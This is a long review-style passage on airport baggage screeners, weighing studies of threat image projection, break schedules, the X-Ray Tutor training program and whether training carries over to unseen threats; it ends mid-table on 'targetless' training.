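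People don't shift their criterion nearly as far as the formula recommends, so it gives a reason to think that TIP could help but not an estimate of how much. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* provides some empirical support. It used millions of searches from a smartphone game and found that detection varied with the logarithm of an item's frequency. If this held for screeners, raising the frequency of threats from almost zero to 3% would improve detection more than raising it from 3% to 50%. A laboratory could hardly test this directly, because at one threat in 365,000 images, a volunteer who judged an image every six seconds would need about 600 hours to see one.

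Airports could also copy the bursts more closely. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes a short search for common targets, with feedback, as a "booster shot" that protected people "at least for a while", and suggests that radiologists might benefit from a similar warm-up. Screeners could do the same on a training computer before a turn at the X-ray machine, without slowing the queue.

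### Does TIP keep screeners attentive?

The case for TIP also rests on vigilance, the ability to stay alert for something that seldom happens. Studies of monitoring tasks have found that people detect fewer signals over time, sometimes within the first hour. FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013) describes a simulated video surveillance task in which people missed about 45% of threats when only two occurred in two hours. The researcher suggested that guards could improve through repetition.

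Baggage screening may not work the same way. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that classic vigilance experiments used signals that appeared only briefly, whereas a screener or radiologist has an image that stays until they move on. Someone whose attention lapses for two seconds can miss a brief signal for good, but a person viewing an X-ray image can look again.

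European rules nevertheless limit screeners to about 20 minutes of continuous image review, followed by at least ten minutes away from the images. In the doctoral thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, Buser (2023) suspects that this limit comes from traditional vigilance research and describes two studies of whether screeners need it.

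In the first experiment, screeners inspected X-ray images in a laboratory for an hour. One group took a ten-minute break every 20 minutes and the other worked straight through. The experiment also varied prevalence, and the screeners showed the usual prevalence effect. But their detection performance held up for the full hour, with or without breaks. Their response tendency did change over the hour, and working for longer may also have caused more distress.

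CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a similar simulated task. Screeners had twelve seconds per image, and if they rejected a bag they had to mark the threat and say whether it was a gun, a knife or an IED. Screeners are less likely to score a hit by luck this way than with a yes-or-no answer.

The second study in the thesis followed screeners at a European airport for four months. They worked in a room away from the checkpoint, in sessions of up to 60 minutes. Their hit rate fell during a session only when they had to analyse many images per minute. They also processed images more efficiently as a session went on, and those who worked longer sessions did not report more distress. Buser concludes that airports could consider sessions of 30–40 minutes.

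This weakens one part of the case for TIP. If skilled screeners can keep up their detection for an hour, TIP has little decline to prevent within a session. It might still prevent a slower decline over months without threats. Fobes and McAnulty (1995), in *Test and Evaluation Plan for Screener Proficiency Evaluation and Reporting System (SPEARS)*, expected this slower decline to matter most because American screeners already worked in short turns. The four-month study can't show whether TIP prevents it, because the study compared session lengths, not screeners with and without projected threats.

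TIP may also affect motivation, though this is harder to establish. Suppose a screener who detects 80% of threats and raises false alarms on 10% of harmless bags inspects 1,000 bags, 29 of which contain fictional threats. The screener will catch about 23 of these threats and raise about 97 false alarms, so nearly one alarm in five will be followed by a message confirming that the screener was right. Without TIP, almost every alarm would lead to a bag search that finds no threat. It seems plausible that these confirmations keep screeners willing to raise alarms.

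Incentives probably can't fully make up for rarity, though. In experiments that set the two against each other, *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards helped people detect rare targets, but prevalence affected their search more.

### What does "no TIP here" teach a screener?

TIP might also do some harm. Given the numbers, screeners could easily take "no FTI" as an all-clear, the mistake Buser and colleagues warn about.

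At a projection rate of 2.9%, a screener who inspected 365,000 bags would see over 10,000 fictional threats. If each passenger had one bag and real firearms were as rare as in 1989, one of those bags would contain a real gun. Guns made up 10–15% of the libraries that Buser and colleagues described, so the screener would see more than 1,000 fictional guns for that one real gun. This experience suggests to the screener that a clear picture of a weapon is a test. It also suggests that when the system reports that there was no test, the colleague who searches the bag will find nothing.

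The danger depends on what happens after the message. If a colleague always searches the bag, the screener's opinion matters less, though a screener who says "it's probably nothing" could still make the search less thorough. If the screener can look again and withdraw the alarm, the mistake could let a real weapon through. Chen and Howe's design has a similar safeguard to the colleague's search, because a separate reviewer who received no feedback checked every test image an observer had marked.

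The second inspection after a hit raises a similar worry. The bag is very unlikely to also contain a real weapon, so screeners could easily come to treat the second look as a formality.

No published study seems to have measured either effect. Airports could do so fairly easily with covert tests if they recorded whether the screener had pressed the button to flag the item before it got through. If the screener flagged the item and then released it, that would suggest false reassurance rather than an ordinary miss, in which nobody noticed the item.

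### Has anyone compared screeners with and without TIP?

The FAA planned to test this with a trial that Fobes and McAnulty designed for Los Angeles International Airport in the second half of 1995. Certified screeners in one terminal would work with TIP and those in another would work without it. Everyone would take a computer test at the start, after four weeks, and eight weeks after that. Each test consisted of 200 black-and-white bag images, 25 of which contained a bomb.

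The study used good criteria, requiring TIP to produce a lasting rise in hits and in d' without a lasting rise in false alarms. Testing screeners off the job also made it possible to measure false alarms, which the TIP device did not record. But the two terminals might have differed in their staff or passengers, and a computer test at 12.5% prevalence is quite different from finding a real bomb at a checkpoint.

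Cormier and Fobes planned a second trial, on checked baggage, for 1996 and 1997 at San Francisco, Atlanta and Manila. It would use the CTX 5000, a CT scanner that picks out possible explosives for a human to judge. Screeners would take a test, work for eight hours without TIP and two weeks with it, and then take another test. The plan had no control group, and its minimum standard was low, requiring only that screeners do at least roughly as well on the second test as on the first. Cormier and Fobes also accepted that they might be unable to separate the effects of learning and motivation.

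No published results seem to be available from either trial, or from any other field comparison of screeners with TIP switched on and off, despite thirty years of routine use. The audit office of the US Congress (GAO, 2016) found that the TSA's TIP records for 2009–2014 were incomplete and that the TSA had not analysed them nationally. Even complete records would not have been enough, because they cover only how screeners respond to fictional threats while TIP is running, with no data on the same screeners without it.

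A proper test would randomly assign airports or checkpoints to work with or without TIP for several months and count how many covert test items each group found. If screeners without TIP caught 80% of the items, a trial would need about 900 covert tests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 85% with TIP, and more if results varied a lot between airports. Regulators might hesitate to switch TIP off for several months, but the number of tests is manageable, since the FAA carried out 2,419 in late 1986 alone.

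## How does computer-based training work, and how much does detection improve?

Researchers have tested CBT far more thoroughly than TIP, though mostly with a single program, X-Ray Tutor. Psychologists at the University of Zurich built it with aviation security experts and installed it at Zurich Airport in 2002. Schwaninger (2005) writes in *Increasing Efficiency in Airport Security Screening* that his group first looked for a program to buy, but those on the market had small image libraries, and their makers had concentrated on copying the X-ray machine's functions, such as turning an image into a negative or picking out edges. The group wanted screeners to recognise a threat within the first 3 to 5 seconds, before using any of those functions. By 2005, the TSA was using X-Ray Tutor at airports across the United States, as were 17 airports in Germany.

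### How the program chooses an image

X-Ray Tutor follows a theory that people recognise an object by matching it to views they already have in memory. The library therefore shows each item in six basic positions: the easiest view, two rotations about the horizontal axis (45° and 85°), the same two about the vertical axis, and one of 45° about both. Software then makes mirror images of each view and turns them within the plane of the picture:

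6 views × 4 mirror versions × 3 rotations = 72 images per item

In 2005 the training library had 500 items and therefore 36,000 images. The TIP libraries that Buser and colleagues described had about 250 objects, each shown from four angles. The difference is smaller than the image count suggests, because the training library included mirror images, which add much less than new angles, but it still had six real views of each item instead of four.

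Screeners don't need to see all 72. For each screener, the program tracks each item separately, recording whether the screener found it, how long that took and how difficult the screener rated the image. Every item first appears in its easiest view, in a simple bag with little lying over it. Once the screener finds it reliably, the program introduces harder views and shows the ones the screener has trouble with more often. When angle is no longer a problem, the program increases superposition and then the bag's complexity.

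If a screener recognises a certain grenade from every side but keeps missing a certain knife when it is edge-on, the next sessions will show the edge-on knife again and place the grenade under a tangle of cables. The program merges items with bags during the session, drawing on more than 6,000 bag images, so the screener can't memorise the pictures.

In adaptive training, the images get harder as the screener gets better, so it is hard to see progress from the training scores. To measure progress, Schwaninger inserted a fixed set of test images from time to time, the same for everyone.

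### One training session

A session normally lasts 20 minutes and covers 150 to 300 images, or one every 4 to 8 seconds including the feedback. An image stays on the screen for up to 15 seconds, and the screener can use the same enhancement functions as at work. A screener who sees a threat clicks on it and then on "Not OK". If the bag seems harmless, the screener clicks "OK". The screener then moves a slider to show how confident they are.

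The program immediately shows whether the answer was right. If the bag contained a threat, the threat flickers, and the screener can open a window with an ordinary photograph of it and an X-ray image in the easiest view. Seeing the difficult and easy views together should help the screener link them in memory. At the end, the program shows the screener how they did.

This feedback covers harmless bags too, so screeners learn about their false alarms as well as their misses. Training also shows screeners many more threats than TIP does. If half the images contain a threat, as they did in the Zurich group's first large experiment, a screener sees 75 to 150 threats in one session. The average screener in the study by Buser and colleagues saw 345 threats in half a year of TIP.

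### Do screeners learn to find bombs, or just the bombs in the library?

Schwaninger and Hofer (2004), in *Evaluation of CBT for increasing threat detection performance in X-ray screening*, trained 72 screeners who had never had computer-based training (CBT) or special training in bombs. They combined X-ray images of 125 improvised explosive devices (IEDs) with 16 bags each and asked eight expert screeners to rate the difficulty of the combined images. They put 64 of the IEDs in the training library, in four blocks of 16.

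Before starting each block, the screeners took a test on the 16 IEDs they were about to study, so every test used bombs they had never seen. Four groups of screeners took the blocks in different orders, so an easy set of IEDs would come early for one group and late for another and couldn't create a false impression of progress. The tests used the most difficult bags, showed each image for 4 or 8 seconds and gave no feedback.

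The screeners completed an average of 28 sessions in six months, a little over nine hours in total. Their d' rose by 71%, and most of that gain came by the twentieth session. In a subgroup of 52 screeners who averaged 31 sessions, d' rose by 84%.

A 71% rise in d' is a big improvement, though it does not mean that screeners found 71% more bombs. In a preliminary test, on other images, the average d' was about 1.9. A screener with that d' who makes misses and false alarms at equal rates would have 83% hits and 17% false alarms. Raising d' by 71% would give about 95% hits and 5% false alarms, fewer than a third as many errors of either kind.

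Screeners also found bombs faster, in about 3.5 seconds instead of 5, but still took about 5 seconds to correctly clear a harmless bag. Schwaninger and Hofer take this as a sign that the screeners had learned what bombs look like, rather than becoming quicker at inspecting images in general. That makes sense because knowing what a bomb looks like saves little time when there isn't one in the bag.

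The experiment had no group that took the four tests without training, so some of the improvement could have come from getting used to the tests or from other changes at the airport during those six months.

### How does X-Ray Tutor compare with other programs?

The Zurich group later compared X-Ray Tutor with a different conventional program at each of two mid-size European airports. At each airport, some screeners trained with X-Ray Tutor and others with the conventional program, for about 20 minutes a week. Everyone took the X-Ray Competency Assessment Test at the start, after three months and after six.

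The test showed 128 bags, each once with a threat and once without. The threats were guns, knives, IEDs and other items such as gas sprays. They came in pairs that looked alike, and X-Ray Tutor's library contained only one item of each pair. The table shows how much d' rose in the first three months, in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. The researchers kept the d' scores themselves secret for security reasons.

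| Group | Screeners | Items in X-Ray Tutor's library | Similar items not in the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport 1, X-Ray Tutor | 97 | 1.19 | 0.92 |
| Airport 1, conventional program | 112 | 0.08 (not significant) | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Airport 2, X-Ray Tutor | 84 | 1.77 | 1.24 |
| Airport 2, conventional program | 79 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

At both airports the two groups started out almost level, and after three months the X-Ray Tutor group was about one standard deviation ahead. The improvement on similar items outside the library was 70–77% as large as on the trained ones. That is a lot of transfer, but the untrained items were almost the same shape as trained ones. The researchers accept that screeners may have recognised them by their resemblance to particular trained items, and that kind of recognition wouldn't help much with a bomb of a new design.

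At the first airport, six months of training with the conventional program, which many airports use, produced no measurable improvement. An airport that records only whether screeners complete their weekly 20 minutes would not know whether the training was working.

This comparison has two weaknesses, though. The researchers confirmed the X-Ray Tutor group's training time from the software's logs, but for the other groups they had to rely on what the authority and the security companies told them. The test also ran inside X-Ray Tutor and had almost the same screen layout, so only the X-Ray Tutor group had spent months practising with the interface. Familiarity with the interface probably inflated the difference, but it can't explain most of it. It should help about equally with every kind of threat, and at the first airport the X-Ray Tutor group improved greatly on IEDs in the first three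 months and hardly at all on knives.

It is also unclear which feature of X-Ray Tutor caused the improvement. It had more items, more views and new combinations of items and bags, as well as the adaptive algorithm. Researchers could test whether adapting to the individual matters by giving one group the same library in random order. If that group did just as well, airports could get most of the benefit from a bigger image library.

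The screeners were still training when they took the last test, so the results don't show how quickly the skill would fade if they stopped.

### Why do screeners improve most on bombs?

Before training, screeners at both airports detected guns best, followed by knives, other items and IEDs. After six months, the X-Ray Tutor groups detected IEDs at least as well as guns. They now detected knives worst.

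Michel, de Ruiter and colleagues found much the same with 97 screeners at a European airport (*Computer-Based Training Increases Efficiency in X-Ray Image Interpretation by Aviation Security Screeners*). The screeners trained for two periods of about four months and took the same test before, between and after them. Detection improved most for IEDs, which screeners ended up detecting almost as well as guns. The study had no comparison group, and the amount of training varied widely, from a few sessions in several months to several a week.

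The most likely explanation is that screeners had the most to learn about bombs and the least about guns, since they even come across toy guns at work. Detection of gas sprays and electric shock devices, which are also unfamiliar, improved greatly too.

This explanation is incomplete, because knife detection had plenty of room to improve and still gained little. Michel and colleagues point out that knives have few distinctive features, lose most of those when rotated, and resemble everyday objects. An IED is bigger and has several recognisable parts. In a controlled test in 2008, Schwaninger and colleagues found that rotation made little difference to how well screeners detected IEDs, but it did affect how well they detected guns and knives.

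Every IED in the two-airport experiment had a detonator, wires, explosive, a trigger and a power source. Screeners may have learned to look for these parts, in which case the training would help much less with a device that lacks some of them. That possibility matters more now that attackers have begun to build incendiary devices from everyday items such as lithium batteries. CASRA, which now develops X-Ray Tutor, has produced a course on such devices in response to new European training requirements. The IED results provide little evidence of how well that course works.

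### Can training overcome a difficult image?

Hardmeier, Hofer and Schwaninger (2006), in *The role of recurrent CBT for increasing aviation security screeners' visual knowledge*, compared how training affects knowledge and the ability to cope with difficult images. They used the two tests from the 2005 comparison of screeners and novices, one with all kinds of prohibited items in easy views and one with guns and knives that were rotated or partly covered. 334 screeners took both tests before and after two years with X-Ray Tutor, and most trained at least twice a week.

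The screeners' d' rose by 85% in the test of prohibited items but only by 23% in the test with guns and knives. There was no untrained group, so two more years of experience and retaking the tests may account for part of the 85%. But the same people took both tests, and those influences should have improved both scores, so the difference between the two gains is more trustworthy than either figure alone.

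Hardmeier and colleagues conclude that training can do little to improve the visual abilities that difficult images require, so airports should test for them when hiring. This seems too pessimistic. Screeners know guns and knives better than other threats, so training has less room to improve how well they detect them. A test with rotated and partly covered bombs instead of guns and knives might well have shown a larger gain.

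Michel and colleagues found large gains for threats in difficult views, and they argue that training can compensate for rotation. At the first of the two airports, the gap between easy and difficult views was as wide after six months as before, although screeners had improved on both. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because training makes a knife easier to find whether it is rotated or lying flat. X-Ray Tutor also holds back the difficult views of an item until the screener has mastered the easy ones, so six months at 20 minutes a week may not have been enough to close the gap.

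### Does training improve searching or deciding?

In *Two-component model of security inspection*, Ghylin, Drury and Schwaninger tried to measure searching and deciding separately from screeners' response times alone, without an eye-tracker.

Their model divides the response time into search time and non-search time, which includes deciding and pressing the key. It assumes that screeners look around the image more or less at random, so that they find many threats early on and ever fewer later. The share of threats that a screener has detected after t seconds then follows a curve of this form:

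P(t) = P<sub>d</sub> × [1 − e^(−(t − NS)/ST)]

P<sub>d</sub> is the share of threats the screener would detect with unlimited time, NS is the non-search time and ST is the average search time. The formula applies once t is greater than NS. For example, a screener with a P<sub>d</sub> of 90%, a non-search time of 2 seconds and an average search time of 4 seconds will have detected 57% of the threats after 6 seconds. If training halves the search time, the figure rises to 78%, but the share detected with unlimited time stays at 90%. A higher P<sub>d</sub> means the screener recognises threats they would previously have mistaken for something harmless, however long they looked.

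Ghylin and colleagues fitted such curves to the answers of 334 screeners who had not trained with X-Ray Tutor and 82 who had trained with it for an average of 88 sessions, or about 29 hours. Each screener judged 40 images, half of which contained an IED. The curves explained about 80% of the variation on average. The table gives the average response times in seconds.

| Response | Untrained | Trained |
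|---|---|---|
| Hit | 9.1 | 5.7 |
| Miss | 9.5 | 8.9 |
| False alarm | 9.4 | 9.5 |
| Correct rejection | 10.0 | 8.4 |

For hits, the trained group had shorter search times and shorter non-search (decision) times. Training accounted for 8.4% of the variation in search time and 6.2% in non-search time, which doesn't really support Ghylin and colleagues' description of the improvement in deciding as large and the one in searching as small. The safer reading is that trained screeners were quicker both to find a bomb and to recognise it.

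That fits the idea that training mainly builds a memory of what bombs look like, since people who know what they are looking for can also search more efficiently. It doesn't prove this, though, because a model of response times gives only indirect evidence of where people looked, and with 20 bombs per person, each curve was based on at most 20 hits.

The times for harmless bags are harder to interpret. The paper's discussion reports no reduction for correct rejections, but the average fell from 10.0 to 8.4 seconds, a statistically significant difference. Schwaninger and Hofer had found no reduction.

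For security reasons, Ghylin and colleagues multiplied their accuracy scores by an undisclosed constant, but their rule for fitting the false alarm curves can be used to infer something about accuracy. They included only screeners with at least five usable false alarms on 20 harmless images. This covered 90% of the untrained screeners (302 of 334) and 39% of the trained ones (32 of 82), so nearly all the untrained screeners flagged at least a quarter of the harmless bags, while most of the trained ones did not. The finding that training had no effect on the timing of false alarms therefore comes from the minority of trained screeners who still raised many of them.

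The false alarm figures suggest that the trained screeners had not simply become more willing to report a threat. Michel and colleagues found that the gain in d' at their airport came mainly from more hits rather than fewer false alarms, which also points to better detection. However, Ghylin and colleagues compared separate groups of trained and untrained screeners, and nobody tested the trained group before training.

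### Do screeners who train more do better?

Bolfing, Halbherr and Schwaninger (2008), in *How Image Based Factors and Human Factors Contribute to Threat Detection Performance*, gave 90 screeners from two European airports a test of 2,048 images and compared their scores with the hours each screener had spent on X-Ray Tutor. With age held constant, the correlation between training and d' was 0.84 for IEDs, 0.79 for other items, 0.77 for guns and 0.76 for knives. Schwaninger and colleagues found a lower correlation, 0.63 for all threats together, in their controlled test.

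Both studies used the logarithm of the training hours, because the benefit of an extra hour shrinks as the hours add up. On a logarithmic scale, going from 10 to 20 hours adds as much benefit as going from 50 to 100. An airport with a fixed budget would therefore gain more by giving extra hours to its least trained screeners than to those who already train a lot.

These correlations are very high, but nobody assigned training hours at random, so they overstate the effect of training if screeners who train more differ in other ways. Conscientious screeners may train more and also concentrate harder on a long test. There were only two airports, and one that insists on regular training may also be stricter about whom it hires. Older screeners in the study by Bolfing and colleagues trained more, so the researchers had to adjust for age.

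Following the same people over time removes some of these problems. The largest data set covers 5,717 screeners who took the X-Ray Competency Assessment Test once a year for four years and did varying amounts of training in between. Performance improved strongly with training in all four threat categories, both in comparisons between screeners and in comparisons of the same screeners over time. The country had not yet introduced TIP when the study began, so TIP can't explain the early gains.

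Tracking individuals cannot fully separate the effect of training from other influences, because screeners gain work experience and practice with the test as they accumulate training hours. Schwaninger and Wales, who compared two tests taken more than a year apart in *One year later*, concede that they could not eliminate such influences. They consider this limitation acceptable because it allowed them to collect data on so many working screeners. That is reasonable for judging whether screeners are improving, but less so for judging how much of the improvement training causes. The two-airport experiment is better evidence on the second question than the far larger data set, because it compared people who had worked and taken tests for the same length of time.

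### Do the gains carry over to the checkpoint?

In all these tests, about half of the images contain a threat, which is unrealistic. A screener who has learned to recognise bombs under those conditions could still miss them at work, where they hardly ever appear.

Schwaninger, Hofer and Wetter (2007) therefore also looked at TIP scores in *Adaptive Computer-Based Training Increases on the Job Performance of X-Ray Screeners*. They report that screeners who trained with X-Ray Tutor got better at detecting projected threats during their normal work, including threats that were not in the training. This is important support for CBT because projected threats are far rarer than threats in a test, and they appear while the screener is also dealing with a queue of passengers.

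This evidence is not quite conclusive, because a higher TIP score may only mean that screeners press the button more readily. That would raise hits for every kind of threat, so the improvement on untrained items doesn't rule it out. CBT could plausibly have this effect, since a training session resembles the bursts of frequent threats with feedback that made laboratory volunteers readier to say "yes". A separate problem is that TIP scores may not closely follow the detection of real items. Covert tests before and after training would avoid both problems, but these studies did not include any.

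### Who carried out the studies?

Most of the evidence comes from the people who created the product. Besides his own studies, Schwaninger co-wrote those by Michel, Hardmeier, Ghylin, Bolfing and their colleagues. CASRA, which calls X-Ray Tutor its flagship product, says it was founded in 2008 and grew out of Schwaninger's research group at the University of Zurich. A CASRA newsletter (2022) lists Schwaninger as chairman and Hardmeier as director. CASRA's page *X-Ray Tutor 3* advertises the program as "based on scientific studies".

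Commercial ties also existed by 2008, and possibly earlier, since Bolfing and colleagues mention the training time recommended to "customer airports". CASRA also supplies the test that several studies used to measure progress. According to CASRA's *News & Newsletter*, Peru's civil aviation authority chose X-Ray Tutor and will use the assessment tests with it. Airports use these tests to certify screeners, so the same organisation can provide both the training and the exam.

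None of this makes the results wrong. The researchers published their methods in detail, public bodies and Zurich Airport paid for much of the work, and the pattern across threat categories is hard to explain as bias. But a developer's choices matter most in studies like the comparison with other programs. The researchers did not name the two competing products, to avoid harming anyone, so others can't repeat that comparison with the same programs.

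Michel and colleagues cite an experiment by researchers outside the group in which novices became better at detecting knives in X-ray images with practice. To check more directly how much professional screeners improve, an outside team would need to assign them to programs at random and use a test that none of the developers wrote.

The figures also come from flat X-ray images, while airports are moving to CT. CASRA has extended the program to CT, according to the title of its page, *the all-in-one training and testing solution for 3D CT, dual-view and single-view*. Screeners can rotate a CT image, which makes an awkward angle or an object lying on top of the threat much less of a problem. Practice with dozens of views of the same gun should therefore matter less. Screeners would still have to learn what a bomb looks like, so the gains for IEDs seem the most likely to carry over to CT.

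## Does training carry over to threats that screeners have never seen?

A real bomb at a checkpoint will almost certainly look different from every bomb in the training library. How much that matters depends on what is new about the threat. The screener may know the item but not the angle, as when a familiar pistol points straight at the X-ray source. The item may be new but belong to a familiar category, like a knife with an unusual blade. Or the whole category may be new, because nobody thought to put that kind of weapon in the library.

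In the two-airport comparison of training programs, screeners improved 70–77% as much on new items that closely resembled trained ones as on the trained items themselves. Laboratory experiments give some idea of how well training carries over when the resemblance is weaker. They cover new items and new categories, but none isolates the effect of a new viewing angle.

### Do people learn knives, or just the knives they practised on?

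In *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening* (2004), McCarley, Kramer and colleagues asked 16 young adults to look for knives in cluttered X-ray images of bags. In each of five sessions, the volunteers viewed 300 images, 60 of which contained a knife, and received feedback after every answer. Each person searched for the same four knives in the first four sessions. The fifth session used four knives that looked different, so it tested new items from a known category. Half the volunteers started with one set of knives and half with the other.

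| | Session 1 | Session 4 | Session 5 (new knives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 71% | 80% | 76% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Knives the volunteers looked at | 69% | 66% | 69% |
| Hit rate for knives they looked at | 77% | 89% | 85% |
| Average time for a hit | 1.9 s | 1.1 s | 1.3 s |

The volunteers kept five of the nine percentage points they had gained. An eye-tracker showed that practice had not made them more likely to look at the knife, but they recognised it more often when they did. They also needed fewer eye movements to reach it, which fits the shorter search times Ghylin and colleagues found in trained screeners.

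McCarley and colleagues conclude that the skill was largely general, but a University of Illinois press release about the experiment quotes Kramer as saying that the training was mostly specific to the items people had practised on. The figures fit the paper's conclusion better than the press release.

McCarley and colleagues acknowledge, though, that the experiment made things easy for the volunteers. Every target was a knife seen flat side on, and the researchers warned the volunteers that the new knives would look different. The experiment also used only 89 bags, so each came up about 17 times over the five sessions, and some of the lasting improvement may have come from knowing the bags.

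J. David Smith and colleagues had volunteers search crowded displays for members of a category, either abstract shapes or real knives, guns and scissors, according to the University at Buffalo's *Cognitive Studies Have Possible Implications for Aviation Security* (2005). Detection improved while the same targets reappeared from time to time, then fell sharply when the researchers introduced new members of the same category, a pattern Smith calls a "heartbeat".

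But the volunteers kept some of their improvement. Brunstein and Gonzalez (2010), in *Preparing for Novelty with Diverse Training*, point out that people did 6–14% better on new targets than in their first block, with the largest gain in the baggage version of the task. So people in both sets of experiments learned something general but also came to rely on particular items.

The idea for Smith's experiments came from British aviation security, where screeners had steadily improved on a set of test images that repeated from time to time, then did much worse when new images replaced them. This is the only evidence of the effect in working screeners, and the university's account gives no figures for it. Professionals' gains can't be limited to familiar images, though, because Schwaninger and Hofer measured their 71% rise in d' entirely on bombs the screeners had not yet seen.

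### Does a more varied training set help?

In *Diversity during training enhances detection of novel stimuli*, Gonzalez and Madhavan suggest that people in Smith's experiments relied on particular images because they had trained on too few categories. Gonzalez and Madhavan's experiment tested people on an entirely new category.

The researchers sorted prohibited items into five categories: knives, guns, scissors, glass objects and metal tools. One group of students trained on all five categories, another trained on one, and a third did not train. Before each block of 100 images, the students who trained memorised five items to look for. They then had four seconds per image to find and click on one of these items, which appeared in half the images, and received feedback. The next day, everyone searched 100 bags for "dangerous objects" that fitted none of the five categories, such as pointed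 and wire objects. The researchers did not show them these objects beforehand and gave no feedback.

| Group | Hits in training | Hits on the new category | False alarms on the new category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five categories | 72% | 69% | 11% |
| One category | 85% | 35% | 28% |
| No training | – | 30% | 20% |

The narrowly trained group looked better until the threats changed, then did about as badly as the people who had not trained. The students with varied training had more hits and fewer false alarms, so they weren't just readier to report a threat. Familiarity with the bags can't explain their advantage either, because both trained groups had seen the same bags the day before.

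Some of the gap could also reflect what the students thought they were supposed to find, because someone who spends an hour looking only for guns may come to assume that "dangerous" means "gun". Professional screeners work from a list of prohibited items and are much less likely to make this mistake, so varied training may help them less. The statistics also need some caution, because the proof of the paper gives 36 participants but the degrees of freedom in its main test of the new category correspond to 60.

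Brunstein and Gonzalez then separated two kinds of variety, the number of categories and the number of items in each. They trained 72 people on either one category or several, with few or many items per category, and tested them on tools. Tools were the training category for one group and a new category for the others. The researchers report that the best preparation was fewer items from a variety of categories, although they had expected both kinds of variety to help.

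Variety in training images might help for two reasons. The first is that a varied set is more likely to contain something similar to whatever turns up later. The second is that varied examples lead people to form a more abstract idea of what a threat is. If the benefit comes from resemblance, a library needs to cover as many kinds of weapon as possible, and a really new kind will still get through. If it comes from the abstract idea, a modest but varied library might prepare screeners for weapons unlike any in it.

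Some evidence supports abstraction. Brunstein and Gonzalez describe an experiment in which people learned to tell two kinds of drawn flower apart. Those who trained on more varied flowers found the learning harder but did better on new flowers outside the range they had trained on. However, the new flowers still belonged to known categories, and nobody had to search for them in a crowded image.

### Does it help to see more threats in training?

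Madhavan, Gonzalez and Brown (2013), in *The Impact of Target Base Rate on Training and Transfer of Learning*, varied how often threats appeared during training. In three studies with 33 to 36 students each, one group trained with threats in every image, one with threats in half of the images, and one with threats in 20%. The final test always had threats in 20% of the images.

The first study tested the same items used in training, and the other two tested new ones. The paper's introduction describes the new items as coming from new categories, but according to its method section they were metal tools and sharp glass objects, like the training items. In the third study, the researchers also adjusted the length of training so that every group saw 100 threats. The table gives hits and false alarms in the final test.

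| Training images with a threat | Same items | New items | New items, 100 threats seen by everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 71% / 8% | 72% / 42% | 69% / 33% |
| 50% | 78% / 4% | 56% / 19% | 59% / 20% |
| 20% | 72% / 2% | 48% / 17% | 61% / 16% |

Students who had seen a threat in every training image still caught about 70% of the new items, but only because they flagged so many images. Sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups in any of the studies. In other experiments, bursts of frequent threats also made people more willing to say "yes". These results are a good argument against training people only on images that contain threats.

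Madhavan and colleagues conclude that how many threats people see matters more than how frequently threats appear, and recommend showing screeners as many as possible. Their second study doesn't really support this. Students who saw 400 threats in training had a d' of 0.78 on new items, compared with 1.01 for those who saw only 80. With 11 students per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit, but the results show no hint of one. Repeating the same few items more often does not replace showing different ones.

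Across the studies, the average d' was between 1.95 and 2.63 when the items stayed the same, and between 0.78 and 1.27 when they were new. The students were different, so the comparison is rough, but the loss is far greater than the one McCarley and colleagues found. Tools and broken glass vary more in shape than knives do, and nobody told the students what the new items looked like, just as nobody will tell screeners what a real attacker is carrying.

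### Are clear examples better than realistic ones?

Variety makes training harder, but there is an argument for making it easier. *Training Baggage Screeners* (Schneier, 2013) points to a finding by Giguère and Love that people can do better on a realistic test after training on an idealised set of examples than after training on a realistic set.

Their explanation is that people decide by recalling a handful of past cases, and which ones come to mind is partly a matter of chance. Suppose a certain ambiguous shape is a threat in 70% of cases. The best policy for someone who only wants to be right as often as possible is to call it a threat every time, which is right 70% of the time. But someone who recalls a single past case at random will say "threat" only 70% of the time, and will be right in

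0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%

of cases. More practice won't help, because the memories themselves are mixed. If the training set leaves out the exceptions, every memory points the same way and the person reaches 70%. Giguère and Love found no such benefit for machine-learning systems that weigh all their training examples, and they suggest that their findings apply to baggage screeners, among others.

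In baggage screening, though, the exceptions may be the threats. Suppose a certain shape is a phone charger in 99% of cases and a bomb in 1%, and an idealised training set shows it only as a charger. People trained on that set would be right about the shape 99% of the time but miss every bomb. The method improves the share of correct answers, which is a poor goal when missing a bomb is so much worse than flagging a charger.

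A training library can be both varied and clear if it has, for example, one clear view each of a grenade, a gas spray and a switchblade. The few items from many categories that worked best for Brunstein and Gonzalez could form a set like this. Variety and clarity conflict when the unusual examples are also ambiguous. A knife seen edge-on can look like a pen, so people who train on that view learn that a thin metal line could be a knife, but they also become less sure what a knife looks like. In one of the Smith experiments that Brunstein and Gonzalez review, people found 80% of the targets that closely resembled the typical member of a category and 31% of those that didn't.

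X-Ray Tutor avoids much of the problem by showing the clearest view of each item first and the difficult views later. This seems a sensible compromise. Researchers could check it by training one group on clear views only and another on the same clear views followed by difficult ones, then testing both groups on difficult views of new items.

### Can people find threats by learning what harmless items look like?

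"Targetless" training teaches people to recognise everyday items instead of threats. Nobody can list every possible bomb, but most of what passengers carry is predictable, so someone who can recognise nearly all of it could treat anything else as suspicious. Muhl-Richardson, Parker and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in four experiments with novices, reported in *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training*.

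In the first experiment, 60 people sorted X-ray images of single items into categories, with feedback. One group sorted 196 threats into 14 categories, another sorted 196 harmless items into 14 categories, and a third sorted 98 of each. All three groups then judged 168 bags, each containing six items and shown for five seconds. Half the bags contained a threat that nobody had seen in training. These threats belonged to categories that people trained on threats already knew. People trained only on harmless items had seen none of the threat categories in training, though they knew about guns and scissors from everyday life.

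| Training | Hits | False alarms | d' | d<sub>a</sub> with s at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats only | 74% | 38% | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Harmless items only | 62% | 15% | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| Both | 70% | 19% | 1.45 | 1.22 |

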